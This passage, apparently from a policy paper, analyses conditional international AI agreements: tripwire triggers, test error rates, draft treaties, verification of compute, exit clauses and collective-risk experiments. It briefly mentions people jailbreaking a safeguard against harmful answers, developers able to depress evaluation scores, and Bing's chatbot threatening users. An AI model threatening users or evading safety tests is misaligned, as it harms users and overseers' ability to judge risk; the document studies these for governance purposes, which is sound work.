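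The pace may change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing the research. That estimate uses a different index of ability from the task-length figure, so the two should not simply be combined. But if the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the trigger would have to be about 10,000 times below the dangerous level. A sceptical government would also notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

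Naam (2026) argues for the opposite correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal use, and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than those extrapolations. If real work is the better guide to danger, governments have more time than the benchmark suggests.

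The lead-time condition makes staging harder. A sceptical state doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it may still expect models to keep improving. If the early trigger is a score one-hundredth of the dangerous level, the sceptic may think models are nearly certain to reach it. It would then expect to pay the whole 15, and the commitment's value to it would fall back to −7. The early trigger has to leave enough time for preparation but still be one the sceptic does not expect.

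One way to manage both is to spend the first instalment on the preparations that take longest, even if others cost more. Passing the laws that an inspectorate needs and training its senior staff may take years but cost little. If doing this first left only six months of preparation for later, the early trigger could be set at about a third of the dangerous level instead of a hundredth.

### Waiting when mistakes cannot be undone

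A finance ministry that wants to delay the spending has a respectable economic argument. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, but a government that preserves it can still build later. If the government expects to learn more about the value of the wilderness, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, which cost-benefit analysis misses when it compares only average gains and losses. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting will bring information.

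A firm that cannot recover the cost of an investment also has reason to wait until it knows more about whether the investment will pay. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) compares Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on such firms with the wilderness argument.

Both arguments apply to AI. The believer has the conservationist's reason to act early, since a catastrophe cannot be undone, while the sceptic has the firm's reason to wait, since it cannot recover money spent on inspectors who turn out not to be needed. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) notes the same conflict in climate policy, where irreversible environmental damage favours acting early and irreversible spending on pollution control favours delay. The general theory does not settle which kind of irreversibility matters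 more.

If the sceptic in the worked example could prepare overnight, it would spend the 15 only after the trigger, and the promise would be worth 0.02 × (500 − 100 − 15) = +7.7 instead of −7. But when preparation takes longer than the lead time, a state that waits for the trigger gives up the protection altogether. The sceptic's options are then worth −7 if it prepares in advance and 0 if it doesn't, so by its own estimate it is right not to prepare.

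It therefore matters how much of the spending is irreversible. The OECD points out that a policy cost is irreversible when it buys equipment with a single use, such as fishing fleets. If 9 of the 15 instead goes on computer security that the sceptic wants anyway, only the other 6 is wasted if the danger isn't real. The break-even probability then falls to 1.5 per cent, and the sceptic who puts the probability of danger at 2 per cent prepares willingly. Choosing preparation with other uses may be easier than changing a government's forecast.

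The argument for waiting also depends on someone collecting the information, so a sceptic who makes it has good reason to pay for evaluations, even if for nothing else.

### Signing before the evidence or after it

In the worked example, neither state can benefit from the other's efforts while doing nothing itself. In many international problems, though, a country that stays out of an agreement still enjoys much of what the members achieve. Economists have used models of this free-riding problem to study whether countries should sign a treaty before or after they learn how serious the danger is, and several of their results count against conditional promises.

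*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) models a group of N identical countries that each choose whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does damage of γ to every country, including itself. γ is between 1/N and 1, so no country would stop polluting on its own, but all of them would gain if everyone stopped. Treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group, and every country outside the treaty pollutes.

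A treaty with n members is worth keeping only if nγ is at least 1. If it has more members than it needs, one can leave, knowing that the others will carry on, and gain 1 while losing only γ. Countries therefore leave until every remaining member is needed. The number left is the smallest whole number that is at least 1/γ, so worse damage (a higher γ) leads to a smaller treaty.

Kolstad and Ulph then made γ uncertain and compared three points at which countries might learn its true value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 countries and that γ is equally likely to be 0.105 (mild) or 0.26 (severe). Their formulas give these results, on a scale where full cooperation scores 0 and no treaty scores −53:

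| When countries learn how bad the damage is | Members | Average total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| After they have joined and acted | 6 | −37.1 |
| Before they decide whether to join | 10 if mild, 4 if severe | −39.1 |
| After joining but before acting | 4 | −44.6 |

A conditional commitment has the timing in the last row, which has the fewest members and the worst outcome. Suppose ten countries join, enough to make action worthwhile even if the damage is mild. If one leaves, the other nine will still act when the damage is severe, so it loses little by leaving. Other members can reason in the same way until only four are left, and those four act only if the damage is severe. A treaty of ten can also be stable, but with these numbers the probability of mild damage would have to be at least about 94 per cent.

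Kolstad's earlier draft gives more weight to the advantage of flexibility. Members that can adapt to the evidence avoid wasted effort, so they have less reason to leave. When the severe case is unlikely, this may keep the larger treaty together, though the smaller one always remains a possible outcome.

The ranking in the table depends on Kolstad and Ulph's assumption that the world benefits from action even when the damage turns out to be mild. This assumption fits climate change better than an AI danger that may never arrive. In their model, learning that the damage is mild does some harm, because the members of a small treaty then stop acting even though the world would still benefit from action. In the worked example, action is wasted if the danger never arrives.

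Changing this assumption in their model makes the conditional treaty look much better. If there is a 2 per cent chance of severe damage and otherwise no damage, the expected damage from one country's pollution to all 20 countries together is only about a tenth of what that country gains, so nobody wants an unconditional treaty. But four countries will still sign a conditional one and act if the damage proves severe. That is better than no treaty, although the same number would sign if everyone waited for the evidence and negotiated then. Any advantage of signing early would have to come from the time it gives members to prepare, and the model does not include preparation.

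How serious free-riding is for AI depends on the kind of danger. If one uncontrolled model could do the damage wherever someone built it, the effort would need every state with a leading developer, and there may be only two. In that case the worked example is the better guide. If the danger comes from the total number of systems in use, many states could leave the effort to others, as they do with emissions.

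An older disagreement concerns whether uncertainty helps or hinders negotiators. Kolstad contrasts the views of the political scientist Oran Young and the economist Richard Cooper. Young thought uncertainty could help, because states that do not know who will gain from a rule have reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. Cooper thought it got in the way. He studied international agreements on public health and concluded that states seldom cooperate until they are fairly sure that cooperation will bring benefits.

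These views are compatible, because Young was writing about who benefits and Cooper about whether anyone does. With AI, governments are uncertain about both. They could find it easier to agree on a fair rule because they don't know whether an American or a Chinese laboratory will reach a tripwire capability first, but uncertainty about whether the capability is dangerous could stop them from agreeing to anything costly.

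Payments between states may matter more than timing. Kolstad and Ulph describe a three-country model by Na and Shin in which all three countries join if they negotiate before learning who will gain, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. When Fujita extended the model to any number of countries, negotiating before or after made little difference. Fujita attributes this to a different assumption about side payments. If winners can compensate losers, a treaty can survive bad news for one country. This gives some support to proposals to pay for a sceptical state's preparation, though the payments in Fujita's model compensate for differences in gains, not differences in beliefs.

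In Kolstad and Ulph's model, all countries assign the danger the same probability, but the American and Chinese governments may disagree about it. A sceptical government that puts the probability at 2 per cent thinks it probably knows how things will turn out and expects to be among those who paid for nothing, so it does not consider itself uncertain in the way Young's argument requires.

### How long the promise should last

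An agreement can also reassure a doubtful state by ending on a fixed date. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they prefer a limited term followed by renegotiation. Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes change a lot for reasons other than the agreement ("noise"), because the parties find it hard to tell how the agreement is working. Koremenos found the same kind of uncertainty in the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties chose a limited first term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a later study by Koremenos, tested the wider argument on a random sample of agreements. States used fixed terms more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms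 were burdensome.

A renewal date can serve the same purpose as an early trigger. Suppose the sceptic pays 5 for a first term and sees a 20 per cent chance of learning enough to want to continue and pay the other 10. If it would continue in every case where the danger is real, the agreement is worth 8 − 5 − 2 = +1. The sceptic judges the evidence for itself when the term ends, so it does not have to accept anyone else's test, which would suit a president who wants to decide when the time comes.

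A fixed term also has a weakness for the believer, because the sceptic could leave when the inspectorate is half built. Evidence from AI agreements would probably be noisy too, since a year without a serious incident might mean that the rules had worked or that there had never been much danger.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that long agreements are easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Easier enforcement is the usual argument for them, since a state that expects to cooperate for decades has more to lose by cheating today. But states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and they usually prefer different terms. Fearon modelled the negotiation as a contest in which each side holds out, at some loss to itself, in the hope that the other will give way. The longer the agreement will last, the more a side gains from a favourable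 clause, and the longer it makes sense to hold out.

Koremenos and Fearon therefore worry about different risks. In Koremenos's model, states risk being stuck with a bad bargain, so a short term helps. In Fearon's, a short term would reduce haggling but also weaken the threat of losing future cooperation, which deters states from cheating. In a later climate model, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, short agreements that require little of many countries leave everyone better off than long agreements that require a lot of a few, and membership can grow over time.

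That result may not carry over to preparation for AI. Every tonne of emissions a country avoids does some good, even if the agreement lapses the next year, but half an inspectorate may do none. It might be better to guarantee the preparation budget for several years while leaving the duty itself open to renegotiation, so that the sceptic gives up its freedom over only the 15 and keeps it over the 100.

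Fearon's model also explains why the cost transfer may be hard to arrange even though both sides would gain from it. The sceptic needs a little over 7, and the believer would pay up to 145 rather than have no agreement, so they can bargain over any amount in between. The sceptic can hold out longer because it loses less from delay. It thinks there is probably no danger to prepare for, while the believer thinks every month of haggling uses up lead time.

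The believer also cannot see the sceptic's true estimate. A government that privately put the danger at 40 per cent could claim to put it at 2 per cent and have someone else pay half its bill. Holding out for a long time would make the claim more credible, because a government that was secretly worried would have more to lose from delay. The believer could remove the reward for pretending by refusing to pay anyone and insisting on equal shares, but a state that sincerely put the danger at 2 per cent would then refuse to prepare.

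## Draft AI agreements: what triggers an obligation and who decides

The two states in the worked example relied on a trigger that was never wrong and that neither disputed. Researchers have drafted several AI treaties of that kind, but governments have not negotiated one. Anyone drafting one has to say what the trigger is, who decides whether it has occurred, and what happens if they cannot agree.

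### Limits that start later and limits that start now

Some drafts impose the heavier duties only once evidence of danger appears, while others impose limits from the start and loosen them when evidence of safety appears.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let developers continue unless public AI safety institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, in which case the government concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Once a training run exceeded a set number of computing operations, the institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. Ideally, the rules would cover military models too.

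The institutes would choose the size of training run that triggers these duties. They would have a lot of room to disagree, since the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, yet development pauses only if they determine that it is not. This leaves it unclear which rule an institute should follow if it can show neither. Bengio and colleagues recorded that several developers were already in a similar position with their own tests in 2025.

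*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would impose limits at once. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would also ban research into more efficient training, because the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling to about a third each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with 4 × 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today.

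Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a trigger because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Evidence of danger might come from a model that already existed, and governments would then have to control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train its successor. While they waited, chips would spread and states might build secret data centres. This is a serious objection to conditional commitments, and setting the trigger earlier only partly answers it because nobody knows how early is early enough.

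But the sceptic in the worked example valued this kind of unconditional duty at −90. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft treaty, sets its moratorium at the same 10^24 operations. It would also require every party to develop an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it could quickly halt a dangerous training run or withdraw a dangerous model. A state that signed but did not prepare would therefore be in breach before any emergency. However, the draft sets no budget and does not specify who would judge the tests. Scher and colleagues do specify that the members of their inspectorate's governing council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the inspectorate.

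A sceptical government should check what would happen under each draft in a deadlock. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose requires both the United States and China to consent to any lasting change to the thresholds, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely by refusing to relax it. Miotti's treaty would let an international agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The same agency would do the research, so it would be judging its own work.

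### What could serve as a trigger

Training computation is the easiest trigger to check, because a large run takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can make a model more capable without exceeding the limit by using better algorithms or data, giving the model more computation when it answers questions, or training an existing model further. Scher and colleagues add a lower limit of 10^23 operations for such further training. The threshold needs frequent revision, perhaps every couple of months according to one paper that Scholefield and colleagues cite, and each revision requires another negotiation. A sceptical state can also object that a large training run is not evidence of danger. These weaknesses make computation a poor trigger for a pause, though it is a reasonable one for an inspection.

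Capability tests come closer to measuring what matters. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six abilities that might serve as triggers, such as automating AI research or greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software vulnerabilities. To qualify, an ability should carry a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion, unless developers take difficult precautions.

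Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote measured abilities well short of the dangerous ones they were meant to warn of. A model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons is unlikely to help anyone build one, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it could help a novice in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be safe in the real world, but because no harder practical test would remain, Karnofsky proposes that the developer treat it as dangerous.

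A treaty could name such a test, but the test would be slow and expensive, and the developer could influence the result. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and a company that wants a low score has no reason to look for the best wording. Outside testers would help, but Scholefield and colleagues point out that public institutes may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from their own country. Each government would then have to trust the results the other reported.

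Incidents are harder to dismiss than test scores, but people still dispute them, as the argument over the attack on Hugging Face showed. It may be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer was at fault. A government that wanted to avoid an obligation could conceal an incident, and someone who wanted to keep existing limits in place could stage one. The worst problem is that an incident provides evidence only when harm is already occurring. Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless think the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they want compulsory incident reporting now.

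An expert panel could weigh all of this evidence together, but the dispute would then shift to who sits on it. Lennart Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a panel might rank the dangers differently from the governments that appointed it, or be more cautious than any of them. States would regard its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty, and a sceptical state could see it as an unverified risk claim with legal force. Asking the panel a narrow question, such as whether a model passed a named test, would leave it less room to substitute its own judgement.

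### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose two governments agree on a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, and the test flags a new model. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the error rates of real tests.

A sceptical government thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, it would expect 20 to be dangerous and the test to flag 18 of them. It would also expect the test to flag 49 of the 980 safe ones. So 18 of the 67 flagged models would be dangerous, and the government should now put the chance at about 27 per cent.

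A government that believed in the danger started by putting the chance that a model was dangerous at 40 per cent. Among 1,000 such models, it would expect the test to flag 360 of the 400 dangerous ones and 30 of the 600 safe ones. Since 360 of the 390 flagged models would be dangerous, it should raise its estimate to about 92 per cent once the test flags a model.

Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same result, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 38 percentage points to 65. They would still disagree after a clean result, because the believer would put the danger at 6.6 per cent, more than the sceptic did before the test. If an independent second test also flagged the model, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 87 per cent. But two tests of the same ability are likely to share some errors, so the second would usually raise the estimate by less.

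Given the costs and harms in the earlier worked example, holding a model back is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 20 per cent. The sceptic's estimate is 27 per cent, so it should comply, though the margin is small. If it suspected that the test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe models instead of 5, its estimate would fall to about 16 per cent and it would prefer to break its promise. The sceptic could therefore attack the test in good faith after an unwelcome result.

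False alarms also make the promise less attractive to sign. In the worked example, a promise with a perfect trigger was worth +8 to the sceptic, leaving aside preparation. With this test, it is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 400 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 100, or +2.3. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent it would be worth −2.6, and the sceptic would not sign. For the believer, the test lowers the promise's value only from 160 to 141. A sceptical state therefore has good reason to bargain hard over false alarms, while a believing one will worry more about the dangerous models that the test misses.

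If a treaty's obligations begin only when its parties agree that AI is dangerous, they may therefore never begin. The treaty has to specify who runs the test, what score triggers the obligations and what happens if the result is inconclusive. Governments can still disagree about what the score means, provided they have already agreed how to respond to it. Arms-control negotiators have often preferred numerical limits for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and so left less room for rival interpretations than a qualitative rule would have.

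If a treaty names a test result as the trigger, a false alarm could set off its obligations. Suppose testers examined 20 safe models a year, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one. If their errors were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. The treaty would therefore need a procedure for repeating the test, which would use up part of the lead time.

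### Conditions for loosening a limit

If limits apply from the start, the parties need to agree on what evidence would justify relaxing them. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation that anyone may use to train a model, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. The paper grades seven kinds of relaxation condition:

| When the limit loosens | Accuracy about the risk | Verifiability | Protection of sovereignty | Precedent |
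|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition set | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a party withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| When AI-related incidents are absent | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When safety research and society's resilience have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
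| When conditions written later are met | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, and some look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, despite noting that it can be hard to attribute an incident to AI. An incident-free period under strict limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without those limits.

Each condition is open to manipulation. Companies that expected a fixed-term limit to expire could spend the term preparing to expand on the day it ended. If the limit could be loosened only after a particular state joined a global project, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

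Finke grades only one condition, progress in safety, as highly accurate, but developers could pass a test of safety progress without making their models safe. Finke describes a defence against users who try to extract harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no paid tester got past it in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people got past it in all ten within five days.

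Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If, as Finke argues, the last three matter less to governments that believe strongly in the danger, they should matter more to a sceptical one. A fixed term looks much better to such a government, which fits Koremenos's findings on uncertainty and limited agreements.

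Finke recommends a five-year term in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties must then agree to those conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. Unlike in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock helps any party that wants the limits to end. That should reassure a sceptical state, but it also gives that state a reason to obstruct the new organisation's work.

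### Exit clauses in arms treaties

Finke also surveyed how states can end or leave existing treaties, most of them on arms. None of these treaties specifies circumstances that would end it because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a party that wants to leave before then.

Several draft agreements have an escape clause for "extraordinary events", like the one in START. The clause resembles an evidence condition, except that the departing state decides for itself whether the events have occurred. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision, and withdrew again in 2003, citing American hostility. Many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal, but North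 Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships. After an initial term of about 14 years, a party could end the treaty for everyone without giving a reason, as long as it gave two years' notice, and Japan did so.

States that want to escape a treaty's obligations do not always withdraw from it. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking it. No party has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, though Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. If nobody can check compliance, a state can stay in a treaty and cheat. An easy exit may therefore do less damage than it seems to, because withdrawal at least warns the other parties.

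The AI drafts differ on how much warning a party must give before leaving. Finke suggests four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Miotti would require six months' notice.

Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, attack them. Few sceptical governments would sign on those terms. But with only four months' notice, a state that had spent years on preparation could lose its partner in barely more time than AI time horizons take to double, which METR found to be 3.6 months.

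Another weakness of a conditional commitment is that it falls due just when a state may have the most to gain by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise by the United States not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial compared with what such AI would offer. The government may also change, or the same officials may want different things once they have the power. Patell and Guest think such promises are more feasible when rivals are unsure what the technology can do and what the United States intends. They also consider ways to make the promise physically difficult to break.

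Scher and colleagues mention a switch that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chip clusters. A government that objects to foreign inspectors would probably object even more to such a switch.

### Who has to prove the case

The choice of starting point also determines who must produce the evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Some sceptics, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, go further and think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

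Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. An unprecedented disaster may also come without warning. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

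Casper and his co-authors add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

People have demanded evidence in bad faith before, but a sceptical government can fairly answer that this does not make its own demand unreasonable. Casper and his co-authors themselves warn against treating everyone who demands evidence as alike. The two groups are closer on the first steps than their rhetoric suggests. Both want incident reporting and more testing of models, although Casper and his co-authors complain that the 2024 article gives regulators no particular role in either. A conditional commitment needs the information from reporting and testing whichever group is right.

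A stronger answer for the sceptic is that proving a danger does not establish the remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyses the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues open their paper with. To justify a ban, the book would also have to show that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. It argues for both claims far less fully than for the danger.

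Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators in other industries guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. Anyone who accepts an estimate that high will find the case for drastic action hard to resist. Sceptics therefore have to reject the estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and more surveys of expert opinion will not resolve that disagreement.

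Agreement on which kinds of evidence count might help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy can draw on theory, simulation and comparison with past cases as well as on harm that has already happened. A government that accepts this standard can agree to an early trigger instead of insisting that harm be observed first.

Other researchers would put the burden of proof on developers. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that companies should offer "affirmative evidence of safety", as is common in other dangerous industries. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, aims for a new reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Ideally, an AI developer would have to show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, but according to the proposal, nobody can yet do this.

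While the science is this weak, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. A trigger can divide that burden between the two sides. Until a model meets the trigger by passing a named test, those who want to restrain it must show that it is dangerous. After that, the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate.

### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers an explanation of why states often fail to limit their weapons even when both sides would gain. A state will hold back only if it can see enough to know that its rival is doing the same. But inspectors who see that much may also learn where the rival is vulnerable. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely permit, they cannot make a deal.

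With AI, the trade-off could be worse than it was with missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, inspectors could examine training code and data on site but could not remove storage devices. The treaty's technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Any secrets the body learned from a Chinese laboratory would therefore go to the US government, the one Beijing most wants to keep them from.

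The same draft allows surprise inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, but only if every member of the governing council agrees. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own facilities. The veto would protect secrets but leave each country less sure that the other is complying. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

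A conditional agreement that lets development continue until a test shows danger requires someone to test each country's best unreleased models, which are the ones it most wants to hide. To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors mainly have to find chips and check what they are used for, though the draft's ban on research would also require them to interview scientists. A sceptical state may therefore find the idea of a conditional agreement easier to accept than a ban, while its security services object more strongly to the inspections.

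Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find and that finding one with 10,000 is probably feasible. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by satellite and other remote monitoring, then inspections, then devices built into the chips.

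Those devices could ease the trade-off most, because they might show what kind of work a chip was doing with fewer visits from inspectors, but they are also the furthest from ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing versions able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or retrofit old ones, and retrofitting alone could take another year or two.

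If a treaty depended on such devices, work on them would have to begin years before the trigger. Scher and colleagues sketch a path towards an agreement whose first stage includes research on verification, before any limits on training. A government could pay for that research without believing AI is dangerous, but it would need to think it might one day want to check on a rival.

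## Laboratory experiments on uncertain thresholds and conditional promises

The sceptic in the worked example refused to prepare after calculating that it was not worthwhile. Real people do not always act on such calculations. Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave in games where a group must pay real money to avoid a shared loss. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the games raise the same problem of paying for protection that works only if enough others pay too.

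### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the collective-risk game, in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which has to reach €120, an average of €20 per player. If it does, the players keep the money they have left; otherwise they lose it with a probability they know from the start. When that probability was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent, none did.

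The failures at 10 per cent are easy to explain, because a player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20, while a player in a group that pays nothing keeps €36 on average. These groups made the same choice as the sceptic in the worked example. At 90 per cent, however, players in a group that pays nothing keep an average of €4. Half the groups still failed, even though all the players knew the odds and stood to gain from success.

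Ten years later, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* used the 90 per cent version as a baseline and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. Unequal wealth led to an unfair division of the effort.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Milinski's game the players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of uncertainty about the target and about the loss from missing it. Players cooperated as well as before when they were unsure only of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure only of the target.

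*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which measured how the degree of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. Students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. For the others, a computerised spinning wheel picked it from a range centred on 150 after they had bought their chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

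| Where the threshold could lie | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

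The first and last rows come from the 2012 experiment. Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, each extra chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of 20 it is worth only €0.75, so a self-interested player stops buying. The cost and benefit are equal at a range of 15.8 chips.

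The group as a whole should keep buying well beyond that point. Even in the widest range, an extra €1 chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, but only €0.20 to the player who bought it.

As the range widened, players proposed and pledged more but bought less. The average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166 and the average personal pledge from 14.7 to 15.8, while the average player's purchases fell from 15 to fewer than 8. Anyone who saw only the pledges would have thought the groups facing the most uncertainty were the most committed. Barrett and Dannenberg's questionnaire suggests that, under wide uncertainty, players used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

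According to Climate Central, Barrett said that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero before countries' incentives changed, and that this could never happen. The 2014 result is slightly more hopeful, since groups often succeeded when they knew the threshold to within about 3 per cent either way, although they always failed when the margin was 7 per cent.

Those percentages are specific to this game and its prices. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so if the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the theory would have predicted cooperation in every treatment but the widest. A large enough catastrophe can therefore deter people even when they have only a rough idea of where it begins. But doubt about whether there is any danger weakens deterrence. A player who thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that missing the threshold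 would cost anything would value the €15 loss at €0.30, and would not buy another expensive chip even if it were certain to complete the target. The 2012 finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does no harm is therefore no reason to expect cooperation from a sceptical state, whose doubt is mostly about whether the loss will happen at all.

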